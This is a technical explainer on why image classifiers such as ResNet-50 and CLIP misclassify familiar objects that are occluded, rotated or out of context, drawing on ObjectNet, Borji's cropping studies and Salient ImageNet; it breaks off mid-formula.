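# Why image classifiers fail on familiar objects shown in untypical ways

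## What makes a presentation untypical, and five explanations of the failure

An image classifier is a program that picks a category for a photograph from a fixed list. Each category is called a class, and the object named by the correct answer is the target object. Classifiers do well on photographs that resemble the ones they learned from, but worse when a familiar object is partly hidden, upside down, in an unexpected room, or without the person or container that usually comes with it.

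Two examples illustrate the failure. In the first, a shoe covers most of a sock, leaving only a strip of knitted fabric visible above the ankle, and the classifier answers "shoe" instead of "sock". In the second, a close photograph of a face shows bright red lips but no tube, and the classifier fails to give the correct answer, "lipstick". The experiments on this subject measured similar cases, not these two.

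### How a classifier learns, and how an average can mislead

*Do You See What I See?* (2022), an overview of automated content analysis, names ResNet-50 as a popular classifier. This fifty-layer neural network was trained on a million photographs from the ImageNet collection to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. Each training photograph is labelled with one class. The network computes a score for every class from the pixels, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the score of the labelled class. The label doesn't show which pixels belong to the object, so the network can learn to rely on anything in the photograph that helps predict the label.

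The usual measure of success is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is correct. It may fall very little even when the classifier fails on every photograph of a particular kind. ImageNet's standard test set has 50 photographs per class. Suppose a shoe covers most of the sock in three of the 50 sock photographs, and the classifier gets all three wrong. These errors lower accuracy on socks by 6 percentage points, but they lower accuracy over all 50,000 photographs by only 0.006 percentage points.

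Such groups exist inside real classes. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) found a cluster of errors among purses with no visible buckle. It searched ImageNet's training set, which has about 1,300 photographs per class, because the 50 per class in the validation set were too few. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) found that accuracy on the tench, a freshwater fish, depends on whether a person is holding it.

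A classifier with high average accuracy can also rely on the wrong part of the picture. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, separated core features, which belong to the target object, from spurious features, which often occur with it but aren't part of it. They then added visual noise to one or the other. A standard ResNet-50 scored 95.4% on drakes. Noise over any one of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise over parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. Accuracy on triumphal arches and ostriches started at 100%, but heavy noise on the spurious regions reduced it to about 40% for arches and almost zero for ostriches. Singla and Feizi picked the training photographs that showed each feature most strongly, so these figures don't describe the whole class.

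### Five ways to be untypical

An untypical presentation is an image in which something about the target object or its surroundings is rare in the training photographs for its class. This can be the background (a cow on a beach), the co-occurring objects, meaning the people and things that often share the frame (a tench without an angler), or the object's visibility (the sock), pose, form or state. ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in odd places and positions, varies both pose and location. *Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* (2022) reports that most training photographs of the class "soup bowl" show bowls full of food, and that the classifier had mostly learned "soup bowl filled with food", which makes an empty bowl untypical. Backgrounds can also differ in how unusual they are, which *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) treats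 as a quantity.

Both running examples fall into more than one of these categories. The shoe hides the sock and is also a co-occurring object with its own class. Lipstick on lips appears as a film of colour instead of a stick, without its tube and with a face in the image.

The context is everything in the image other than the target object, including the background and any co-occurring objects. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, call the notion of an "out-of-context" image ill-defined. Context may mean the relations between objects or the scene behind them, and "out of context" may mean that the context never occurred in training or only that it is unusual for the class. In their account, the designers of every test set choose a definition when they turn some extra information about the images into a yes-or-no rule and test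 only on the images that satisfy it.

Madras and Zemel tried two rules on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlines and names for the objects and surfaces in them. Their object rule measures how much of the picture each thing fills. For a class Y and a possible cue C it computes

A(C, Y) = E[Area(C) − Area(Y) | Y is present],

the average amount by which C takes up more of the image than Y does. When this exceeds 0.05, C counts as context for Y; road qualifies for cars, grass for cows. An image that contains the class but lacks all its cues is a "hard positive", and an image with a prominent cue but without the class is a "hard negative". Their caption rule works from written descriptions instead: an image that contains the class is a hard positive if its captions differ enough from the average caption for that class.

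The two rules classify different photographs as hard. Cows on pavement are hard under the object rule, because there is no grass, but easy under the caption rule, because the picture is plainly about cows. White cows in a field behind a giraffe are easy under the object rule and hard under the caption rule.

The choice of rule also affects how much a remedy appears to help. Madras and Zemel scored methods by the chance that an image with the object outranks one without it. On the hard images, ordinary training averaged 0.865 under the object rule and 0.826 under the caption rule. A training method that concentrates on the worst-performing combination of class and context raised these scores to 0.911 and 0.849. On an artificial set of birds pasted onto land or water, the same method raised the score from 0.691 to 0.929, so a test on that set alone would have suggested that the problem was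 nearly solved.

### Five explanations and their predictions

The classifier may miss the sock for any of five reasons. The network may have learned to recognize the background instead of the object. It may rely on objects that often appear with the sock, so that the presence of a shoe or the absence of the tube determines its prediction. The training photographs may show too few of the forms, poses or states that the object can take. Too little of the object may be in view for anyone to be sure what it is. Finally, the label may not fit the picture, in which case the error is partly in the label.

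Both kinds of reliance on context are examples of what Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a decision rule that does well on standard tests and fails under changed conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned location. It could also have used shape, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test drawn from the same source as the training images cannot distinguish these three rules.

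Geirhos and colleagues trace the habit to the training objective, which rewards any feature that separates the classes. Once a simple feature suffices, training does not push the network to learn others. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, the network can identify cows by the grass. They also cite a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A shortcut can also rely on part of the object itself. A rule that identifies a purse only when its buckle is visible is as much a shortcut as one that identifies a cow only when there is grass.

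The explanations predict different results when an experimenter cuts out the object and shows it alone, pastes it into another scene, or uncovers its hidden part.

| Explanation | Object alone | Object in another scene | Hidden part uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the background | Gains for objects from odd backgrounds, possible losses for those from usual ones | Accuracy follows the new background | Little change while the background stays odd |
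| Reliance on co-occurring objects | Gains if a misleading neighbour goes, losses if a helpful one goes | Accuracy follows the new neighbours | Little change if the shoe stays beside the sock |
| Narrow coverage | No change | No change | Gains only if the whole object has a familiar form |
| Too little in view | No change for a hidden object; a small one may gain from enlargement | No change, since the same fragment moves | The error disappears |
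| Label does not fit | The error disappears if the label named one object among several | No change if the label is wrong for the object itself | Gains if the labelled object becomes the obvious subject |

Real interventions don't separate the explanations as cleanly as the table does. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, drew boxes around ObjectNet's objects and gave classifiers only the contents of each box. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. Cropping removed the background, but it also removed neighbouring objects, made the banana larger, and left only one object the label could refer to, so the gain doesn't show that the background was the cause. Four of the five explanations predict the gain. The exception is narrow coverage, which may still account for some of the shortfall that remained after cropping.

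Masking has a similar flaw. Singla and Feizi used noise instead of black patches because the networks had never trained on images with such patches, so the patches themselves might lower accuracy. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) avoids retouching by collecting real photographs that contain the companion but not the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. Classifiers that still label these photographs "hummingbird" are using the feeder. This is good evidence that a companion alone can produce the label, but not that classifiers would fail to recognise a hummingbird away from a feeder.

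There is no reason to expect one explanation to account for every failure. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examines all 676 apparent mistakes that a classifier with 89.5% top-1 accuracy made on 20,000 ImageNet images. Experts had already listed every acceptable class for each image. In 298 cases, about 44%, the five reviewers found the classifier's answer correct or arguable, or the original label at fault. Of the 378 genuine mistakes, 64.0% confused two similar classes. Another 14.3% involved an object that resembles an ImageNet class but does not belong to any, such as a chinchilla classified as a hamster. The reviewers attributed 13.8% to spurious correlation, including a "desktop computer" in a scene with a desk, a monitor and a mouse but no computer. The remaining 7.9% showed unusual examples of the class, which is close to the narrow coverage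 explanation.

These shares come from errors on ordinary test photographs, where untypical presentations are rare, so they can't be used to rank the causes of failure on hidden socks. The reviewers also had no category for photographs that show too little of the object. But labels, context and narrow coverage each account for some of one classifier's errors.

### When context helps and when it harms

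A short calculation shows how two of the explanations can be true of the same photograph. Let y and y′ be the classes "sock" and "shoe", o what is visible of the object, and c the context. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given o and c is proportional to P(y) × P(o, c|y). Assume that o and c are independent given the class, so among sock photographs, the look of the sock does not vary with its surroundings. Then P(o, c|y) = P(o|y) × P(c|y), and the log-odds of the two classes become a sum.

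log[P(y|o,c)/P(y′|o,c)] = log[P(y)/P(y′)] + log[P(o|y)/P(o|y′)] + log[P(c|y)/P(c|y′)]

The terms on the right stand for how common the classes are and what the object and the context each contribute. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that the classes are equally common, so the frequency term is zero. A fully visible sock favours "sock" by 50 to 1, and the context, which includes a shoe, favours "shoe" by 10 to 1. The combined odds are 5 to 1 for "sock" (in natural logarithms, 3.9 − 2.3 = 1.6). If the shoe then covers all but a strip of the sock, that strip favours "sock" by only 3 to 1. The context still favours "shoe" by 10 to 1, so the combined odds become 10 to 3 for "shoe".

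The context had exactly the same weight in both photographs. The error occurs only when the sock is covered and the context is present. Uncovering the sock corrects the answer, and so does removing the context, which leaves the right answer ahead by 3 to 1. An experimenter who only uncovered the sock would attribute the error to visibility, while one who only cropped out the context would attribute it to the shoe.

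Under the invented odds, 100 of every 130 photographs that look like this one show shoes and 30 show socks. A classifier that uses the context and always answers "shoe" is right about 100 of them, while one that ignores the context and always answers "sock" is right about 30. Using the context therefore improves average accuracy here, although it gets all 30 socks wrong.

Relying on context becomes harmful overall when the odds in use differ from the odds in training. On a sock shop's website, a foot in a shoe may be as likely to carry the label "sock" as "shoe". The context then favours neither label, and the strip of fabric favours "sock" by 3 to 1, so a classifier that still applies its old 10 to 1 for "shoe" will be wrong most of the time. Relying on context is also harmful when the classifier gives it more weight than even its training photographs support. If the classifier treats the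 shoe as 100-to-1 evidence, it will favour "shoe" by 2 to 1 even when the sock is in full view. Failures on fully visible objects in familiar forms are therefore much better evidence of over-reliance on context than failures on hidden ones.

*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) accepts that context is informative but finds that current models score 5 to 11 percentage points lower on objects shown alongside things they don't usually appear with. People also use context, and respond faster when an object appears where they expect it, but Geirhos and colleagues note that missing context affects their answers much less. Teaching models to rely less on context has a drawback. Madras and Zemel found that models that did better on hard positives tended to do worse on hard negatives, so a model that recognizes a cow without grass is also more likely to report a cow in an empty field.

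The independence assumption is weakest for the sock. A strip of fabric above a shoe is common in photographs labeled "shoe", so the strip's value as evidence depends on the shoe beneath it. The formula is a way to tally evidence and does not describe what happens inside a neural network. Singla and Feizi sketch a different assumption, that spurious features add no information about the label once the core features are known. This is reasonable for an ostrich in plain view, but when only a strip of sock is visible, the core features no longer determine the class, and the surroundings do add information.

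### Is the tube part of the lipstick?

The class list in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) gives ImageNet's full name for the class as "lipstick, lip rouge". In ordinary English, "lipstick" can mean either the stick or the colour on someone's lips. Singla and Feizi define a core feature as one that is always part of the object's definition, so whether the tube is core or spurious depends on which definition we use.

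If the class "lipstick" means the product sold in shops, the tube is a core feature, and a photograph of painted lips is mislabelled because it doesn't contain the target object. If the class means the pigment wherever it appears, the tube is a spurious feature, and a classifier that relies on it to recognise lipstick has taken a shortcut, since painted lips clearly show the target object. If the class includes both the product and the worn colour, the tube is not a core feature because it isn't always present, and a failure on painted lips suggests that the training photographs show too few of the forms lipstick takes.

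Whether a feature counts as spurious also depends on how the test is worded. In their first trials, Singla and Feizi asked workers to call a feature spurious if removing it would not change the label. They dropped this wording after workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. The same test would make the tube spurious even if "lipstick" means the product on the shelf, since a bare stick of lipstick is still lipstick.

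For doubtful classes, Vasudevan and colleagues used the test images in preference to the dictionary definition to decide where a class ends. This method is close to circular for lipstick. If nearly all the photographs show tubes, the class comes to mean tubes, and worn lipstick falls outside it instead of being an untypical presentation. The photographs may well be like this. *Flexible image analysis for law enforcement agencies with deep neural networks* (2024) concludes, from tests on items such as hats and neckties, that ImageNet mostly shows objects apart from the people who use them. However, sunglasses seem to be an exception, and lipstick was not tested. An experimenter who wants to count painted lips as a failure must first say what the class includes, whereas a sock under a shoe clearly still belongs to its class.

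## Household objects photographed in odd places and positions

ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs, as many as ImageNet's standard test set. They show 313 kinds of household object, including socks and lipstick, in randomly chosen rooms and positions. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built the collection because most image datasets draw on photo-sharing sites such as Flickr, where people post the pictures they want others to see. Few of those pictures show, for example, a chair lying on its back in a bathroom. If the training and test photographs both leave out such chairs, the test can't show whether a classifier would recognise one.

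ImageNet has 113 of the 313 classes too, so a classifier trained on ImageNet can take the test on those classes without further training.

### How the workers took the photographs

Barbu and colleagues hired people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to photograph their own belongings at home. Each worker chose an available object from ten kinds and read a description of one to four words. The researchers didn't show an example picture, because workers might have looked for objects that resembled it. The instructions specified one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations.

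Rotations are hard to describe in words, so the worker's phone showed a rectangular block with labels on two faces, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the block from the object's usual pose to the required one. The block then stayed on the screen over the camera image while the worker posed the real object to match it. Workers could match the pose to within about 20 degrees.

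The random choice of room is meant to break the link between an object and its usual surroundings. The room would contribute nothing to the log-odds formula given earlier if every class appeared equally often in all four rooms. A classifier that has learned to associate teapots with kitchens gains no overall advantage from that here, and it may lose accuracy in the other three rooms. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that some links remain: people hold certain objects more often than others, some classes often come in particular colours, and objects that are hard to turn keep more of their usual poses.

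The 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs, of which about half passed the checks. Many workers who didn't own the object photographed a picture of it on a screen, and this alone ruled out 23% of the images. The checkers had instructions to reject only clear violations, so they kept photographs in which the object was merely hard to recognise.

These rules make ObjectNet a test of odd places and positions, but they leave out both running examples. Barbu and colleagues removed photographs that showed faces, so the dataset has almost no pictures of lipstick on someone's lips. Socks do appear, but the workers posed them as separate objects, and other things rarely cover more than a small part of the target object. For soft objects like socks, the instructions specified the overall direction but not how the fabric lay.

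ObjectNet has no training images because Barbu and colleagues wanted to stop classifiers from using shortcuts that training and test images from the same source can share. Its licence, reproduced on Hugging Face's *ObjectNet* page, forbids using the images to tune a model. Every image has a thin red border that marks it as test material in case it ends up in a training set collected from the web. Testers remove the border before running a classifier.

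### A fall of 40 to 45 points

Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), all trained on ImageNet. For the 113 classes that appear in both datasets, accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The drop was about the same when they counted any of the classifier's top five guesses. Newer classifiers did better on both datasets, but the gap did not close. In a preliminary trial, seven people reached about 95% accuracy when asked which objects were in each scene.

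Accuracy varied widely between classes. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, had a top-1 accuracy of 29% over the shared classes. It recognised plungers, safety pins and drills in 60% to 80% of their photographs, but French presses, pitchers and plates in fewer than 5%. If the training photographs mostly show plates with food on them, plates may suffer from narrow coverage, like the soup bowls described earlier. Barbu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

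Barbu and colleagues tried to trace the overall fall in accuracy to the three things they had varied: room, viewpoint and rotation. For each class, they ranked the rooms by accuracy, then averaged the scores at each rank over all classes. The top-ranked room averaged about 15 points above the bottom-ranked one. The same procedure gave a gap of about 15 points for viewpoint and 20 for rotation. They concluded that all three matter, and that testing only in the better conditions would mostly restore the accuracy seen on ImageNet.

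This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ranking the rooms by accuracy produces a gap even when the room has no effect. A shared class has about 164 photographs on average, or 41 per room. For a class with 29% accuracy, chance alone would put the best of four rooms about 15 points above the worst, which is the entire reported gap. For the three viewpoints, chance would produce about 10 of the 15 points. These figures are somewhat too high for the full set, because accuracy varies less by chance in very easy and very hard classes. Still, picking the best conditions after seeing the scores will raise accuracy whatever the cause of the errors. The room may well matter, but experiments that paste the same object onto different backgrounds are a better test. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tests the effect of rotation directly by showing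 objects upright and turned.

Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet. They trained only the last layer of ResNet-152, which turns the network's features into a score for each class. With eight ObjectNet photographs per class, accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39%. It reached 45% with 16 photographs per class and only 50% with 64. An earlier survey had found that eight photographs per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on eleven other datasets.

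Retraining the last layer gave only a small gain, which suggests that the network's features are poor for these photographs. If the network already computed features that identify a chair in any position, and the last layer merely gave too much weight to the living room around it, retraining that layer should have corrected many more of the errors. Narrow coverage in the training data would explain the poor features, since a network trained on few images of the underside of a chair is unlikely to learn features for it. But the features might also be poor because the object is small or crowded by other things, and changing the framing could test this.

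### Borji's boxes

ImageNet photographs usually show one object close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show part of a furnished room. Borji argued that Barbu and colleagues had therefore mixed up two tasks, recognising an object and making sense of a whole scene. A classifier that labels a photograph of a mug on a desk as "desk" has not necessarily failed to recognise the mug. Counting a result as correct if any of the classifier's top five labels matches doesn't fully solve this, because all five may name other objects in the room.

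His remedy was the boxed test described earlier. He drew boxes in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes. When several objects of the class stood together, such as chairs around a table, he tried to include them all. He ran six classifiers on the boxes, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, which Barbu and colleagues had also used. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) later used the boxes to test object detectors, which have to locate objects as well as name them.

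Accuracy on the boxed objects was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for full photographs, and 20 to 30 points higher than Borji measured on full photographs with his own code. His full-photograph scores were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not use test-time augmentation, which combines the classifier's answers to several altered copies of an image. The larger figure is the better estimate of how much the boxes help, because nothing else in the procedure changed.

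Even with the boxes, classifiers score lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Borji added 30 points to the best published ObjectNet score, a generous allowance for the boxes, and still found a gap of at least 15 points. Cropping doesn't change the pose of a chair on its back or the angle of a teapot seen from above, so pose and viewpoint could explain some of the remaining gap, as could unusual designs, poor light and wrong labels.

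Bananas gained about 43 points, far more than the average class. This made them the second-easiest class in the boxed test, so their shape and position can't have been the main difficulty. Safety pins were the easiest class for almost every classifier, with or without the box. Borji looked through the photographs and found that they usually show a single pin in someone's hand, probably at about the same distance from the camera each time, so the workers had in effect already framed the pins for the classifier. ResNet-152 correctly classified only three benches and two plates in the whole collection, even though a bench is much larger than a safety pin.

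Borji's bar charts show accuracy for each of the 113 shared classes, but he gives exact figures in the text only for bananas. For 20 classes, including socks but not lipstick, he also shows photographs that ResNet-152 classified correctly and incorrectly, arranged by its confidence. It got some of the sock photographs right, so it can sometimes recognise a sock that is not on a foot.

### What a crop changes

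As the banana example showed, a box changes several things at once, and another of Borji's experiments gives an idea of how much. He took 1,000 photographs from COCO, 100 for each of ten classes such as chairs, cows and umbrellas, with an exact outline of the object in each. On average, the box around the object covered 32.7% of the photograph, and the object filled 58.1% of the box. These averages imply that the object takes up about 19% of the full photograph. When the box is cropped out and enlarged to the size the network requires, the object fills 58% of the input, about three times as much as before. Cropping to the box also removes roughly five-sixths of the background.

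Borji trained three small ResNet-18 networks, one on the full photographs, one on the boxes, and one on the outlined objects against a dark background. Each network was pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on 70 photographs per class in its own format. On the remaining 300 photographs, the full-photograph network scored 66.9%, the box network 78%, and the outline network 80.3%.

This design partly answers an objection to the ObjectNet result, that the classifiers had been trained on close-ups and might have done badly on whole scenes only because such images were unfamiliar. Here, the first network had been trained on whole scenes and still scored 11 points lower than the one trained on boxes. The answer is only partial because 70 photographs per class may be too few to undo what the network had learned from more than a million.

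Going from box to outline added only 2.3 points, or about seven photographs out of 300, which could easily be chance. Once the surroundings outside the box were gone, the remaining background around the object seems to have mattered little for accuracy. It mattered more when Borji rotated, shifted or resized the objects. The outline network coped best with these changes, followed by the box network and then the one trained on full photographs.

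None of this separates the effect of the object's size from the effect of the clutter around it. A test on ObjectNet could do so by shrinking each boxed object back to its original size and placing it on a plain background. If accuracy stayed high, that would suggest the clutter caused the errors on the full photographs, whereas a drop to the full-photograph level would suggest the object was too small. The test would be imperfect because plain backgrounds are also untypical.

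Cropping out the surroundings can also remove useful evidence, which is why Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, an early version of his analysis, called context a two-edged sword. Cropping to the boxes improved accuracy overall, so for these older classifiers and these photographs, the harm from small objects and crowded surroundings outweighed any help from context. Accuracy may still have fallen for individual classes while the average rose.

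Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, reached a similar result without drawing boxes. They enlarged each ObjectNet photograph and kept only its centre, where the objects tend to be. This alone raised the top-1 accuracy of every ImageNet-trained classifier they tested on ObjectNet. When they compared framings centred on nine different points in each photograph, the central one gave the right answer much more often than the others, by up to 23 percentage points. They attribute this to the tall, narrow format of phone photographs, and warn that a classifier could improve its ObjectNet score by learning to zoom in on the middle, without getting better at recognising objects in unusual poses.

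The same enlargement did not help CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI trained on images paired with text. CLIP classifies a photograph by choosing the class name that fits it best. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that it needs some background and does badly with tightly cropped objects. The benefit of cropping therefore depends on the classifier as well as the photographs, and Borji's gain of 20 to 30 points cannot be assumed to hold for models trained differently.

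### Photographs that are hard for people

Some of the remaining errors may be due to the dataset rather than the classifier. While drawing his boxes, Borji collected photographs that he thought people would struggle with too. In one, a hand covers much of a sock, the closest ObjectNet comes to the sock under a shoe. Others show a fan blurred by its own motion, a hammer in shadow, a printer in dim light, and a pet food container identifiable only by the writing on it. He also found a pillow, a skirt and a tray that he considered mislabeled, and groups of classes that are easy to confuse, such as bath towels, bed sheets and dishrags.

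These cases fall under three of the five explanations. Too little of the hidden sock is visible, the odd helmet and orange on his list are forms that training photographs rarely include, and the pillow's label doesn't fit. A classifier that ignored the background could still misclassify all of them.

Borji did not count how many of the 18,574 photographs were this hard. He describes his inspection as qualitative and somewhat anecdotal, and his impression that photographs easy for ResNet-152 also look easy to people rests on the same kind of inspection. These hard cases do not contradict the figure of about 95% for people, because Barbu and colleagues asked their seven participants to name objects while seeing the whole scene, which is easier than naming an isolated object from a crop. Barbu and colleagues also noticed hard photographs, mostly of unusual specimens or from viewpoints that hide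 the object's shape. If people fail on about 5% of the photographs, those failures are far too few to explain a fall of 40 points.

Accuracy measured without a time limit also doesn't show how much effort people need to recognise an object in a photograph. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by several members of the ObjectNet team, proposes measuring an image's difficulty by how long it must flash on a screen before people can classify it. This would allow a fairer comparison on the sock behind the hand, since it would show whether people recognise it at a glance or have to work it out.

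### Cropping ImageNet-A, and odd objects without clutter

In *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, Borji (2023) repeated the cropping test on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 web photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. He used 393 of them, from 11 classes including acorns, bananas and toasters. Ten classifiers averaged about 5% top-1 accuracy on the full photographs. He then cropped each photograph by hand to the labelled object. The crops were blurrier than the originals because they contained fewer pixels, but accuracy rose considerably, and in all 11 classes.

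Every class gained, which is good evidence that clutter or small size contributes to these failures. The size of the gain is less informative on ImageNet-A than on ObjectNet, because ImageNet-A's makers chose photographs that one classifier got wrong. That classifier's accuracy therefore starts near zero, and almost any change to the images can only raise it. Other classifiers share many of the same errors, so they will benefit too, though less. Taesiri and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58% just by enlarging the photographs and keeping the centre. ObjectNet does not have this flaw, since nobody chose its photographs by whether a classifier failed on them.

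The main part of Borji's 2023 work uses D2O, a test set of 8,060 images in 36 categories. He picked the images for their oddness, and most contain a single main object, so there is little clutter to remove. They include photographs, drawings, clay models and the output of image generators. On the 29 categories that also exist in ImageNet, ten classifiers averaged about 30% and the best reached about 60%, compared with a best score of about 91% on ImageNet itself. Unfamiliar forms, rather than clutter, can explain most of this shortfall, though a drawing of a rabbit differs much more from the training photographs than a real chair on its back does.

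Labels can also mislead, as the hardest category in D2O shows. Classifiers did worst on kites, which they often mistook for parachutes, balloons or umbrellas. Those mistakes would be natural for a toy kite, but the ImageNet class "kite" is a bird of prey. If the D2O images do show toys, a classifier trained on ImageNet had no correct label to choose, and the low score reflects a mismatch between the two meanings of "kite".

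### Scores after 2021

The classifiers in these experiments mostly date from 2012 to 2019, so their scores are out of date. Taesiri and colleagues provide a later comparison that includes CLIP. The last column of the table counts a photograph as correct if the classifier gets it right in any of 36 framings, from very wide to very close. This gives classifiers a large advantage, since random guesses would score 31.85%.

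| Classifier | ImageNet, one framing | ObjectNet, one framing | ObjectNet, any of 36 framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16% | 14.23% | 49.17% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 36.18% | 69.60% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75% | 30.89% | 70.30% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03% | 66.32% | 89.59% |

ResNet-50 and CLIP are almost equal on ImageNet, yet CLIP scores 30 points higher on ObjectNet. Average accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will recognize a teapot on its side. Taesiri and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's training on a vast collection of internet images, which exposed it to many more poses, styles and shapes. This supports the explanation that older models failed because their training images were too narrow in range. Architecture alone is unlikely to be the cause, because ViT-B/32, which is from the same family of networks as CLIP's image component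 but was trained on ImageNet, did no better than ResNet-50. But this CLIP model is also larger than ViT-B/32 and learned from text instead of fixed class labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more varied training images.

Failures on the any-framing test are more informative than successes, because with 36 attempts some correct answers will be luck. When Taesiri and colleagues extended the test to 324 framings, ResNet-50 still failed to classify 23% of the ObjectNet photographs correctly in any framing, and CLIP failed on 7%. Since none of these crops corrected the errors, the surroundings and the size of the object can't fully explain them.

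CLIP's 66.32% comes from a 2023 test of a model that OpenAI released in 2021, so it doesn't show how well the best models of 2026 perform. Models trained since 2021 on larger collections may do considerably better. Researchers still use ObjectNet. For example, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) includes it among its tests of whether vision-language models resist deliberately altered images. The 2023 result is also an average over classes. Because ResNet-152's accuracy ranged from under 5% on plates to over 60% on safety pins, a 30-point rise in the average could have come from nearly every class or from about half of them, and the average doesn't show whether accuracy improved on socks and lipstick.

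## Classes learned together with their wearer or user, such as sunglasses

People usually photograph sunglasses on someone's face, and at least one classifier seems to have learned the two together. *Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* examined why VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, misclassifies some photographs of sunglasses. When a face was in view, the network classified the image correctly and relied on both the glasses and the skin around them. When the face was hidden or out of the frame, it output labels such as "shoe shop" and "loudspeaker".

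A heatmap showed which parts of the picture the network relied on. A small extra component was trained to combine the network's internal feature maps into one heatmap for each class, while the network itself stayed fixed. The training rewarded heatmaps that covered as little of the picture as possible and preserved the network's answer when everything outside them was dimmed. The heatmaps are coarse, with seven cells on each side, so in an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers a square of 32 pixels. Glasses are often less than 32 pixels tall, so the heatmap would probably include some of the face even if the network used only the glasses.

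The wrong answers are better evidence, but they come from a few example photographs, and there is no count of how often the network fails to recognize sunglasses without a face. The answer "shoe shop" may also reflect goods on display in the background. If so, the new surroundings matter as much as the missing face. ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses" with similar photographs, so some errors on either class are only confusions between the two labels, though this can't explain the answer "loudspeaker".

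The same study found that VGG-16 had mostly learned "rugby game" in place of "rugby ball". This class is broader than the intended one, whereas "face wearing sunglasses" is narrower, so the two mistakes require different tests. A network that has learned "rugby game" is likely to report a ball in photographs of a match where none is visible, so these photographs can reveal the first mistake. Testing for the second requires photographs of sunglasses without a face, such as a pair lying on a table, which a network that has learned "face wearing sunglasses" is likely to miss.

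In *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (2024), Zhang, Feng and colleagues stated that a ResNet trained on ImageNet fails to recognise a balance beam when no children are present, but their experiment mostly tested the opposite situation, children without a visible beam. They further trained an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on 15 difficult classes and divided each class's photographs into five groups. To find the groups, they used CLIP to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, then looked for patterns in those numbers that correlated with the network's scores and errors. They masked the target object and identified the groups in which the network still gave the right class most often.

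To describe each group, Zhang and colleagues retrieved similar captioned images from a web collection and had ChatGPT summarise the captions. For balance beams, the summaries described the two most biased groups as small children playing and the women's uneven bars. The network could apparently label an image "balance beam" from the children or the gymnasium alone. The beam alone might also be enough, so the network wouldn't necessarily miss a beam without children.

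The groups were also small, averaging ten validation photographs each. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images whose subgroups are already known, Zhang and colleagues correctly identified 57.5% of the subgroups on which a network did badly. That was better than the methods they compared it with, but any one description still has a good chance of being wrong.

### How Salient ImageNet finds companions

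An experimenter who suspects that a classifier uses faces to recognize sunglasses can collect photographs with and without faces. This doesn't work for accompanying objects that nobody has thought to test. In the Salient ImageNet method, people instead judge only the features that the network already uses.

Singla and Feizi began with a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training, which means that it learned from images altered to fool it. The units inside such a network tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. Its last hidden layer has 2,048 units, and the score for each class is a weighted sum of their activations. For class i and unit j, the importance of the unit is

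importance(i, j) = r̄ⱼ(i) × w(i, j),

where r̄ⱼ(i) is the unit's average activation over the training images that the network assigns to class i, and w(i, j) is the weight that connects the unit to the score for that class. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important units for each class. They chose this measure over one based on errors because a network can classify every photograph in a class correctly by using a companion. A search through its errors would then find nothing.

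Next, they showed workers on Mechanical Turk the five images that activated each unit most strongly. Heatmaps marked the regions responsible, and altered copies of the images exaggerated whatever the unit detected. The workers also saw the class's name, its definition and three example photographs. Five workers decided whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, the unit counted as spurious for that class.

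This first round covered 232 classes, including those with the highest and lowest accuracy. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-unit pairs to be spurious, spread over 93 classes. For each pair, Singla and Feizi then took the 65 training photographs of the class that activated the unit most strongly and used the unit's activation map to mark the region responsible in each one. A second group of workers compared the photographs with the strongest and weakest activation in each set of 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious pairs, most of these workers agreed that the maps highlighted the same thing throughout.

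The last step was the noise test. If x is the image, m is the map with values from 0 to 1, and z is random noise, the altered image is

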